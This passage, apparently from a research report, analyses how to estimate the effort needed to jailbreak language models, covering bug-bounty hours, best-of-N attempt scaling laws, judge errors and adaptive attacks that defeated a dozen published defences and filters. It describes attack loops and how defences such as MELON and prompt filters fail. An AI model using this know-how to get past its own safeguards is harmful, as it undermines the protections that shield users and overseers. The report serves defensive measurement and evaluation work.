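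They apply the rule to candidate attacks instead of hours. None of their 1,000 randomly assembled candidates was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so if the sample was representative, at most about 0.3% of the pool would work. But the pool contains over 100 million candidates, so as many as 300,000 could still work.

### A contest with 200 entrants and no break

If 200 entrants each spend 15 hours on a contest and none finds a break, the total is 3,000 hours. With 95% confidence, the mean time to a break is then at least about 1,000 hours, or roughly six months of full-time work for one person.

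But suppose only ten of the 200 had the skill to succeed. The other 190 would have failed even if an expert could break the defence quickly, so we learn nothing from their hours about how long an expert needs. The relevant exposure is 10 × 15 = 150 hours, and the bound falls to about 50 hours. If the mean were 50 hours, each of the ten would have had a 74% chance of finding nothing in 15 hours, and the chance that all ten found nothing would be about 5%.

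Since nobody succeeded, the organiser cannot tell from the results whether there were 200 capable entrants, ten or none. The two bounds differ by a factor of twenty only because they are based on different assumptions about how many entrants were capable.

Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants in Anthropic's bug bounty worked 4,720 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The rule of three then gives a lower bound of about 1,570 hours on the mean time to find one. If only one hour in twenty came from someone capable of finding one, the bound would be about 80 hours.

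A later bounty shows that this worry is realistic. Against one version of the filters, its entrants found no jailbreak that got nearly fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bound calculated from the bounty hours would not have applied to those experts.

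Assuming an even 15 hours per person is also a simplification. In the indirect prompt injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that the 50 most active of 464 participants made about 88% of the attempts, so the number of participants may give little idea of who did the searching.

### When the hazard is not constant

Mixed skill makes the pooled hazard fall over time even if nobody's own hazard changes. Suppose ten of 200 entrants each have a 2% chance per hour of a first break and the other 190 have no chance. The pooled hazard starts at 10 × 0.02/200 = 0.1%, or one break per 1,000 hours. After 50 hours each, about six of the ten have succeeded and left the pool. The remaining four or so are now among 194 people, and the pooled hazard has fallen to about one break per 2,600 hours. An analyst who looked only at the later hours might think the system had become harder to break, when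 most of the capable attackers had already left.

Targets of unequal difficulty have the same effect. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) took a set of harmful prompts and made 10,000 random variants of each. The share of prompts still unbroken followed the exponential curve expected from a constant hazard only at large numbers of attempts, when the hardest prompt in the set dominated the results. The paper measured attempts instead of hours, but a contest with easy and hard targets should behave similarly.

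One remedy is to give each target its own baseline hazard. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this with a Cox model, a standard tool of survival analysis, counting how many attack strategies it takes to jailbreak an agent. The hazard for harmful goal i is

h_i(s) = h_i⁰(s) × e^(βx),

where s is the number of the strategy, h_i⁰ is the goal's own baseline, and x describes the attack. In that paper x is mainly the language of the attack, with English as the reference. In a contest it could be the entrant's experience, so that e^β would show how many times higher the hazard is for a professional than for a beginner on the same target. The model needs breaks to work with, however, and cannot rescue a contest that had none.

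Preparation time causes a more serious problem. If an attack takes 40 hours to prepare, its hazard is zero until hour 40, so it cannot appear in a contest where everyone works for 15 hours. Inviting another 2,000 people for 15 hours each would raise the rule-of-three bound elevenfold without testing for this attack, because only hours beyond each person's fortieth count. The 100-hour jailbreak shows that attacks this slow exist, yet the average active entrant in Anthropic's first bounty worked only about 26 hours.

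In Anthropic's public demo, all four participants who passed every level did so in the last two of the seven days, which hints that the hazard can rise. If the hazard had been constant and the work spread evenly over the week, the chance of this would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. With a constant hazard and half the work done in those two days, the chance would have been 6%. The late finishes were probably partly due to participants having to pass seven levels before reaching the eighth. The cash prizes, announced on the third day, may also have attracted stronger entrants.

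If the demo had closed after five days, an analyst assuming a constant rate of success would have counted about 2,640 hours without a full pass and estimated a mean of at least 880 hours per pass. The final figures give 3,700/4, or 925 hours per pass, so that bound would have held narrowly. Concluding that the levels were impassable would have been a mistake, because the first full pass came within the next day.

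Analysts can allow for a changing hazard with a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/η)^k), in which η sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits this curve, among others, to conversations in which a language model under attack eventually becomes inconsistent. With enough observed failures, the data determine k. With none, the analyst has to choose it, and the choice matters enormously. For n entrants who each work T hours without a break, the 95% bound is

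η ≥ T × (n/3)^(1/k).

In the 200-entrant contest, a constant hazard (k = 1) gives a mean of at least 1,000 hours. If the hazard rises in proportion to the time worked (k = 2), the lower bound on the mean is about 110 hours. If the hazard falls with time worked (k = ½), the bound is about 130,000 hours.

Entrants' hours are not independent if people try the same things. Suppose the 200 entrants form 20 chat groups and everyone in a group tests the same ideas. The contest covers only about 20 × 15 = 300 distinct hours, and the bound drops to 100 hours. Entrants who have read the same public list of jailbreaks also duplicate each other's work, even if they never talk. Timm and colleagues correct for a similar problem among their automated attacks by measuring how many techniques two attacks share, so that ten near-copies count as little more than one.

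Shared attacks bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If one person finds an attack and passes it to friends, H/d comes out too low. Counting only each person's first break does not remove the friends' copied breaks.

### The first break among many attackers

When many people attack at once, the first break comes much sooner than any one of them should expect to succeed. If n people work independently, each with hazard λ, the chance that none has a break after t hours is

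(e^(−λt))^n = e^(−nλt).

The time until the first of n people succeeds also follows an exponential curve, with a hazard n times one person's hazard λ, so its mean is 1/(nλ). If people differ in skill, the mean is one divided by the sum of their hazards. If 200 people would each take 1,000 hours on average, the first break comes after an average of 5 hours. By then they will have worked an average of 1,000 hours in total, the same amount of labour as one person working alone.

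With ten skilled people whose individual mean is 50 hours, the first break also comes after 5 hours on average. The two explanations of the 200-entrant contest therefore give the same forecast for another crowd like it, although their estimates for one skilled person differ by a factor of twenty. A contest is a better guide to how soon a similar crowd would break a similar system than to how long an individual expert would take. Adding people doesn't shorten preparation, however. If everyone must first prepare for 40 hours, the mean time to the first break is 40 + 1/(nλ) hours, which stays above 40 however large the crowd.

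The formula also shows why the shortest discovery time is a poor measure of strength. The fastest discovery against the Sonnet 4.5 filters took 30 hours, the longest of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, but those filters also received the fewest attempts. More attempts would tend to produce a faster discovery. Cunningham and colleagues therefore rely mainly on vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

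A lone attacker's expected time to break a system is the individual mean, 1/λ, for someone with that attacker's skill. A person who can spend b hours succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−λb), so 100 hours against a system with a mean of 1,000 gives a chance of about 10%. A gang that hires 20 equally skilled people can expect a break after 50 hours instead of 1,000, but it still pays for 1,000 hours of work. Gray Swan's chief executive recalled that entrants could usually break leading models within about a day, which seems to be the time until the first of many entrants succeeded. One person would have needed longer, by a factor that depends on how many were trying.

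When a system has many attackers, the expected time until the first one succeeds is usually the one to use. If 300 hobbyists each spend 10 hours on a system with a mean time to break of 1,000 hours, each has about a 1% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. If that person posts the attack online, the other 299 can use it too. If successful attackers keep their methods secret, the defender should look at the expected number of successes, which is three.

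### What an organiser would have to record

Besides hours and first-break times, the organiser would have to record when and why each entrant stopped working on each target. The reason matters because the standard methods assume that entrants who stop would have been as likely to find a break as those who carry on. The estimated time to break will be too short if people leave when they run out of ideas, and too long if the best entrants leave for better-paid work.

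Hours are hard to measure because server logs miss the time people spend thinking or practising on another model. Sharma and colleagues calibrated their logs with a survey, paying $50 per response and telling people that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. They also checked for automation by excluding queries sent too fast for a person, which changed the total by less than 150 hours. Their total is still uncertain, and the rule-of-three bound could be anywhere from about 1,080 to 2,470 hours. In their later bounties, Cunningham and colleagues asked for a time estimate with each submission, but such data would leave out people who never had anything to submit.

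Some of the logged activity may not be attacks. Cunningham and colleagues counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because others might have been using the free access for ordinary work.

The organiser should measure skill before the contest, so that the results cannot influence the rating. Sharma and colleagues asked applicants whether they were newcomers, hobbyists or full-time bug hunters, and had a language model score their applications for skill. They published the spread of experience but not the hours each group worked. With those hours, an analyst could have replaced a guess like "ten of the 200" with a count. An organiser could also add an older, weaker system as a practice target. The people who broke it quickly would be a reasonable estimate of the skilled group, even if nobody broke the main system.

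An analyst would also need to know who worked together or shared material, and when the organiser changed the target. The organiser should keep the system's responses, because a break the judge misses is recorded as a censored observation. Timm and colleagues' automatic judge missed 24% of the responses that human reviewers counted as harmful. Anthropic could check the grader in its demo because it had kept the records. It found that a rerun would have changed 0.26% of the results, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who were stopped at the last level.

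## How does success grow with the number of attempts?

Because organisers rarely publish hours, a cost estimate often has to start from attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one break is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an attack that has a 1% chance of success per attempt (p = 0.01). The chance of at least one break rises to about 60% with 90 attempts and 98% with 400, although the attack itself has not improved.

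Tests usually cover a list of harmful requests. ASR@N is the share of these requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once in N attempts. If each attempt on request i succeeds with probability p_i, ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^N. The single-attempt rate, ASR@1, is the average of the p_i, and lists with the same ASR@1 can have very different ASR@N at larger N.

### Three targets with the same single-attempt rate

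Three hypothetical models each have an average single-attempt success rate of 1% over a long list of requests. On the even model, every request has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. On the mixed model, the chances follow a Beta(1, 99) distribution. (A Beta distribution describes a quantity between 0 and 1, with a shape set by α and β and a mean of α/(α + β), here 1/100.) About 63% of requests have a chance below 1%, and 9% have a chance below 0.1%, while a few have much higher chances. On the all-or-nothing model, 1% of requests work every time and the rest never do.

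For the mixed model, the average chance that a request survives N attempts is

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N × 99(1 − p)^98 dp = 99/(N + 99),

so ASR@N = N/(N + 99).

| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | Attempts per request to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | 299 |
| Mixed | 1% | 50% | 91% | 1,881 |
| All-or-nothing | 1% | 1% | 1% | impossible |

Under the mixed model, each failure is evidence that the request is hard. After N failures, the next attempt has a 1/(N + 100) chance of working, which is 0.5% after 100 failures and 0.09% after 1,000. The pooled hazard fell for the same reason in a contest whose entrants varied in skill.

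On the even model, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to break a request for the first time. On the mixed model, the average is infinite because the hardest requests need so many attempts, even though half of the requests break within 99. The average would be finite on a real list, but it could depend almost entirely on a few requests. An estimate of attacker cost should therefore include the number of attempts needed to break a stated share of requests, such as half or 95%.

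Real defences can differ in this way too. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, behind each of two defences. SAGE, which tells the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of attempts. LlamaGuard, a separate filter, stopped 95.6%. About 19 times as many attempts succeeded against the filter, yet the attack succeeded at least once on 10 of the 100 requests with the filter and 12 with SAGE. If all requests had been equally hard, the formula would have given about 99 for the filter and 21 for SAGE.

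The filter came close to the all-or-nothing model because the attack sent the same prompt every time, and the filter nearly always returned the same result. In a run with another model behind the same filter, 10 requests got through on all 100 attempts and 86 never did.

### Why averaging gives a power law

Hughes and colleagues reported in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) that success over a list of requests grows in a regular way. Their attack makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and sends new versions until one works. On most of the leading models they tested, with text, image and audio inputs, they found that

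−log ASR@N ≈ a × N^(−b),

where a and b depend on the model and the type of input. When ASR@N is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken. Multiplying the attempts by a fixed factor then always divides the unbroken share by a fixed factor. If b = 0.5, halving the unbroken share takes four times as many attempts, and halving it again takes another fourfold increase.

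This is surprising because, by the basic formula, the chance that any single request survives should shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalyzed the data on 159 requests and confirmed that the chance does shrink exponentially for each one, so the power law appears only in the average across requests.

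After N attempts, an attacker has broken nearly all requests whose chance of success per attempt is well above 1/N and hardly any whose chance is well below it. The unbroken share is therefore roughly the share of requests with a chance below 1/N. If that share is proportional to (1/N)^b, the unbroken share falls as N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a list whose hardest requests follow this pattern always gives a power law at large N and, under mild conditions, that a power law implies this pattern.

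The mixed model has b = 1, since 99/(N + 99) is close to 99/N when N is large. The even model has no very hard requests, so its curve stays exponential. A real model, Llama 3 8B, was a similar exception. Hughes and colleagues' attack broke every request on it within the budget, and the unbroken share fell faster than any power law.

The exponent b depends mainly on the hardest requests on the list. An organiser can lower it by adding a few very difficult scenarios, without changing the model, so it is risky to apply an exponent from one contest to another.

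### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of difficulty to predict success at larger budgets. They make n attempts on each request, count the breaks, and find the Beta distribution that makes those counts most probable. For a Beta distribution, the exponent b equals α. They then carry the measured ASR@n forward:

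ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if an attacker breaks 60% of requests within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the unbroken share should fall from 40% to about 16% at 1,000 attempts. A smaller α means slower progress. (Feng and colleagues write the opposite at one point, but their formula is clear.)

The method was tested on 159 requests, with 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, it predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the basic formula, had an average error of 12 points. Its error was larger because it treats any request with no break in 100 attempts as unbreakable.

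The tests also showed that the ranking of attack methods after one attempt may not hold after more attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a model trained to write attack strings when each had one attempt, but had overtaken it by the 15th.

A small error in ASR can mean a large error in the number of attempts. In the worst of the 12 cases, the method predicted an ASR of 82.5% at 1,000 attempts, but the true figure was 88.6%. The attack had reached 76.3% at 200 attempts. If success followed a power law between 200 and 1,000 attempts, it passed 82.5% at about 390. In that case, the six-point error overstated the required attempts by a factor of about 2.5.

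For estimating attacker cost, it is more useful to predict the number of attempts needed to break 95% of requests. In three examples, Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to predict totals of 466, 382 and 197. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These errors are small enough for most cost estimates, but even the largest true number is only 2.4 times the 200 attempts used to make the predictions.

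Contest results would be harder to extrapolate from. When Feng and colleagues used only 40 requests, about the number of scenarios in a Gray Swan contest, the average error rose to 2.9 points. Giving each request a random number of attempts also increased the error somewhat. But in a contest, the number of attempts may depend on difficulty. Because prizes reward easy breaks, entrants may make the fewest attempts on the hardest scenarios, which determine the curve at large N.

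### Requests that never break

If each attempt at a request has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, so 100 failures are not enough to conclude that the request is unbreakable.

Zhang and colleagues had this problem with SAGE. After 100 attempts per request, their attack had broken 67% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 22% on Qwen2.5-7B and 15% on Gemma-2-9B. An ordinary Beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking, so they added a share of requests with no chance and fitted a Beta distribution to the rest. The resulting curve gave 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 attempts, well below the measured rates. They discarded its predictions for 1,000 attempts, which were 64.5%, 21.5% and 14.4%, still below the measured rates for 100.

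Their explanation is that some requests broke on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely, and a single Beta curve cannot describe both groups well. Their fitting method may also have contributed. They matched averages and spreads, whereas Feng and colleagues maximise the probability of the data and start their forecast from the measured ASR, so it always matches the data at that point. If α is wrong, though, the forecast will still be wrong beyond it.

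The uncertainty about ASR after more attempts can be very large. On Llama, 33 requests were still unbroken after 100 attempts. If they are all unbreakable, ASR stays at 67% however many more attempts the attacker makes. If each has a 0.3% chance of breaking per attempt, another 900 attempts would break about 31 of them and raise ASR to 98%. The data cannot rule out the second case, because the rule of three allows a chance of up to about 3% per attempt for any single one of them.

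A forecast's starting point can be unreliable when breaks are rare. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the Gemma test, the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%. But the share of requests broken fell from 15% to 8%, because about 20 successes happened to fall on fewer requests. A forecast based on the second run would have started at roughly half the level.

### Does the curve turn exponential?

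Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack can change the shape of the curve. Without an attack string, the unbroken share fell as a power law. When they added strings that an algorithm had optimised to defeat the safeguards, the curves for weaker models such as Llama-3.2-3B fell faster, and they fitted

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

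Here ν corresponds to b, and μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has, say, a 0.5% chance of breaking on each attempt, μ is about 0.005. For a stronger model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, the curve stayed close to a power law even under attack.

The extra term can greatly change a cost estimate. Suppose 10% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and the power-law exponent is 0.5. The power law alone leaves 3.2% unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Adding the extra term with μ = 0.005 leaves about 0.04%.

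*Escaping Alignment* attributes the exponential fall to the length of the list, because the hardest request on any finite list eventually dominates the average. In its 10,000-attempt experiment, the exponential fall began later for larger random subsets of the 400 requests, as expected if list length is the cause.

This is good evidence about that experiment, but it doesn't establish whether Halder and colleagues' explanation is right. The experiment used random noise instead of optimised attack strings, so it did not test whether a strong attack removes the nearly safe requests. Repeating the subset test with Halder and colleagues' attacks would support their explanation if the exponential fall began at the same number of attempts however many requests were on the list.

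*Escaping Alignment* also disputes the power law itself. In its model, the logarithm of a request's chance of success per attempt follows a bell curve across requests. This makes extremely hard requests rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the exponent keeps rising as attempts accumulate. On Qwen2.5-7B, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would roughly halve the share of unbroken requests at the first exponent and divide it by almost eight at the second.

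If the exponent rises, a power law fitted to early attempts will overstate attacker cost. Feng and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their predictions of ASR@1,000 were too low in nine of the 12 cases and too high in two.

### Judge errors accumulate

Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 0.3% of its answers as harmful. The basic formula then implies that the model will appear to fail on 26% of requests after 100 attempts at each, and on 95% after 1,000. False positives can therefore account for almost all of the measured success at large N, even if their rate is negligible for a single attempt.

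Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, none counted as a success. They then collected 100 answers to each request. A judge that looks only for the absence of refusal phrases counted success on all 50 requests, while a stricter language-model judge counted 25. Some answers were incoherent or irrelevant, and the first judge may have counted these as successes because they contained no refusal phrase. The stricter count is probably a better estimate, but without a human check nobody knows how many of those 25 successes are genuine.

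*Escaping Alignment* tested its judges against 500 answers that its author labelled by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. Only 14% of the answers flagged by the main judge, Granite Guardian, were actually harmful, compared with 79% for a stricter judge, the HarmBench classifier. The errors were worst on the 20 hardest requests, which matter most at large N. Of the 97 labelled answers to those requests that Granite alone had flagged, only 2 were harmful.

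These errors alone can produce an exponential curve, because they give even a safe request a chance of appearing to break. With Granite as the judge, every request on Qwen2.5-3B appeared to break often enough for the exponential fall to begin at about 100 attempts. With HarmBench judging the same answers, five of the 400 requests survived all 10,000 attempts, and on the fitted curve the exponential fall begins at about 20,000. Halder and colleagues also used a language-model judge, so false positives could account for some of their exponential term, especially if optimised attack strings produce strange answers that the judge misclassifies.

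Missed breaks have a milder effect than false positives. HarmBench caught only 30% of the harmful answers that at least one of the two judges had flagged. If a judge misses breaks at random and catches 30%, the attacker appears to need about 3.3 times as many attempts as they really do. That factor stays roughly the same as N grows, whereas false positives eventually make every request look broken. An organiser could remove most false positives by having a person check the first accepted break on each request and continuing the test if that break is false. This takes few checks when the judge is reasonably accurate.

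### When attempts are not independent

The formula applies only if each attempt is an independent chance of success. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their early data did not meet this condition. They had sent the same prompt 100 times to a model set to always give its most likely answer, so the 100 attempts were essentially one. They reran the experiments with random variation in the answers and recommend reporting how many distinct responses each request received.

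Varying the prompt can matter even more. One attack on Llama-3.1-8B behind the LlamaGuard filter made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. It succeeded on 13 requests when it reused the same prompt and 57 when it reworded the prompt each time. A count of attempts is therefore of little use without some measure of how much the attempts differed.

The formula fails when entrants learn between attempts, much as a constant hazard fails when they need time to prepare. Suppose an entrant has no chance of success on the first 30 attempts and a 10% chance on each later one. The first 30 attempts give no successes to fit a curve to, but the chance of at least one success by the 60th is 96%. The curve can also flatten once an entrant runs out of good ideas.

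*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* covers four types of attack, including one that refines its prompts as it goes. It plots success against computing power instead of attempts and fits a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, possibly below 100%. A power law, by contrast, eventually approaches 100%. Both curves may fit the results of a test that stops early about equally well, even though they imply very different costs for the last few requests.

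An attack discovered for one request can also work on others. Suppose an attacker wants answers to 100 requests, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If every request needs its own discovery, the attacker should expect to make about 10,000 attempts. If the first success is a universal jailbreak that works on all the others, about 200 are enough, half to find it and half to use it. The two cases look the same until the first success. The scaling laws cover only separate discoveries, so they can greatly overstate the number of attempts needed to break a whole list.

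### How far the predictions have been tested

The table compares predictions with measurements at the same or larger budgets. The last three rows come from *Escaping Alignment*, which reports errors in the unbroken share as typical factors. A factor of 2 means the prediction was half or twice the true share.

| Method | Attempts per request used for the fit | Tested at | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
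| Each request's observed rate | 100 | 1,000 | 12 points on average |
| Beta curve starting from the measured ASR (Feng and colleagues) | 100 | 1,000 | 1.7 points on average, 6 at worst |
| Beta curve plus unbreakable requests (Zhang and colleagues) | 100 | 100 | 3 to 12 points too low |
| Power law | up to 100 | up to 10,000 | factor of 1.4 to 20 |
| Beta curve | up to 100 | up to 10,000 | factor of 1.25 to 1.9 |
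| Bell curve for the logarithm of each request's chance | up to 100 | up to 10,000 | factor of 1.04 to 1.2 |

The bell-curve model did best in the hundredfold test, but its own author ran the comparison. The test also used the plain Beta curve, and the version that starts from the measured ASR might have done better. Both language models tested were small, with three and seven billion parameters, and the attack added noise directly to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider cannot do to a closed model. A shorter check with random changes to the text supported the bell-curve model's general form but gave different fitted parameters.

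Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well the exponent can be recovered from limited data. Fitting the distribution of difficulty gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the logarithms. They used artificial data with a known exponent, so the test does not show that real attacks keep the same exponent at larger budgets.

For automated attacks that vary prompts at random, a tenfold extrapolation therefore has reasonable support, and a hundredfold one is supported by tests on two small models. None of these tests used attempts by human contest entrants. No test covers more than 10,000 attempts per request, but a script that sends seven prompts a minute would pass that number in about a day if the vendor did not close the account first.

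## Why have defences that looked strong failed against attackers who adapt?

Curves that predict success from the number of attempts assume the attacker keeps using the same kind of attack. An attacker who studies a defence and designs a new attack for it can succeed much sooner than the curve predicts. Attackers have repeatedly beaten defences this way, first those for image classifiers and then those for language models.

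### Static and adaptive tests

Suppose the restaurant adds a filter that blocks any message to its chatbot containing the word "recipe". The owner tests it on 100 jailbreaks that used to work. The filter blocks the 97 that contain the word and the other three still work, so the ASR is 3%. This test is static, because the attacks predate the filter. In an adaptive test, a customer who knows about the filter rewrites all 100 to ask how the cook makes the soup, and 95 of them work.

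Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. Other researchers use the term more loosely. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), it covers automated attacks that observe the results of each try and revise the next one. The paper recorded the highest attack success rate against each defence on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, this rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

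Contest entrants adapt in this looser sense. They change their approach based on how the system responds, but they may not know what defence they are facing.

Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive tests can come from extra attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) compared a fixed set of prompts with an attacker who had ten tries. The attack success rate rose by 8 to 40 percentage points, and ten tries would have raised it somewhat even if the attacker had learned nothing between them. But the rise was uneven enough that, on one of the two models, the fixed-prompt test had ranked two defences in the wrong order.

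### What happened with image classifiers

An attacker can make a program that labels pictures (an image classifier) label a cat as a dog by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Attackers usually calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output, then change the pixels in the most damaging direction. Many defences made this calculation unhelpful without eliminating the damaging changes.

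One such defence randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. The strongest attack its designers tried was tuned to a few random patterns, and the classifier still got 32.8% of pictures right. They dismissed an attack on many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues calculated their changes to each picture by averaging over random patterns, so that the changes worked however the picture was resized and padded, and accuracy fell to zero.

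Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They broke six completely and one partly, but could not reduce the claimed robustness of the other two. The designers of these two defences had already tested them with strong attacks and made modest claims. Under Athalye and colleagues' attacks, the classifier with one of these defences was correct on 47% of pictures, and the classifier with the other on 15%.

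By 2020, nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 of these defences and circumvented them all. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without redesigning it for their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and used only well-known tools. The designers could have found the weaknesses themselves, so a statement that a defence passed an adaptive test is weak evidence unless it also describes how hard the testers tried.

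### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; presented at USENIX Security 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, the rates exceeded 90% for most of the 12.

The defences work in four ways. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text to the prompt; Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to resist attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate filters. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a request for a summary. If the agent still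 takes the same actions, the instructions to do so probably came from an attacker.

All the attacks follow the same loop, in which the attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores them, keeps the best and changes them. Nasr and colleagues ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods calculate which changes of wording should help, much as the attacks on image classifiers do with pixels.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks, using its earlier scores.
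- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising candidates again and again.
- People write and revise attacks by hand.

The table shows results for the search, which had up to 800 attempts at each scenario. The scenarios come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. The static attack is a template supplied with AgentDojo. Every row uses Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

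| Defence | Static ASR | ASR of the search | Median attempts to first break |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 |

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to attack the remaining four defences. The attack success rate reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different task from the one assigned. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

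A 0% success rate for a static attack can be meaningless as evidence of security. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios.

The last column of the table comes closest to measuring attacker cost. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised the number of attempts from 13 with no defence to 14, while PIGuard more than tripled it. PIGuard also cut the share of user tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

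But these medians leave out the scenarios that the search never broke, which is the same mistake as averaging only the successful times. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the reported median is 73.5 attempts, but the search broke only 47% of scenarios. Because the other 53% survived 800 attempts, the median over all scenarios must be above 800.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with over 500 entrants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, including $8,000 for the winner. Entrants wrote one text at a time on a web page and watched the agent's reasoning and actions. The organisers hid the models' names and did not tell entrants that a defence might be present. Each challenge was beaten by at least one entrant.

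For each defence, the organisers also ran the same scenario without it. MELON cut the share of successful submissions on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The filter is unlikely to have helped attackers, so entrants may have reused attacks that had already worked in the version without it. The scoring also rewarded short attacks, which encouraged entrants to keep resubmitting a successful attack with words removed. These rates are therefore a poor measure of the effort needed for a first break, but the MELON result suggests that a defence can fail in a contest and still make attacks considerably harder.

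A few of the published rates are 0.0%, which seems to conflict with the report that people beat every challenge. Rounding may explain some of them. The published rates may also follow the contest's stricter rule, which required the agent to finish the user's task as well as the attacker's.

Human entrants and the search both attempted 29 scenarios. The entrants as a group broke all of them, while the search broke 69% with 800 attempts at each. Nasr and colleagues conclude that people were more efficient, with the best entrant needing as few as 50 attempts. However, a scenario counted as broken if any entrant succeeded, and the 50 attempts exclude those made by everyone else. If 200 people each made 20 attempts at a scenario, they would have made 4,000 attempts, five times as many as the search.

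Comparing the search with individuals is fairer. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. The search had only one run per scenario, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 attempts. Results varied greatly between runs, so several short runs might have beaten one long one.

### People with half an hour and a chat window

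In 2024, many defences had impressive results against automated attacks that sent a single message. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced testers an ordinary chat window and up to 30 minutes per harmful request. Up to three testers independently tried each of 240 requests, and human reviewers and a language model checked the successes. Over 90% of the successes took more than one message.

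| Defence | ASR of six automated attacks combined | ASR of people | Average time of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 0% | 70.4% | 16.5 minutes |

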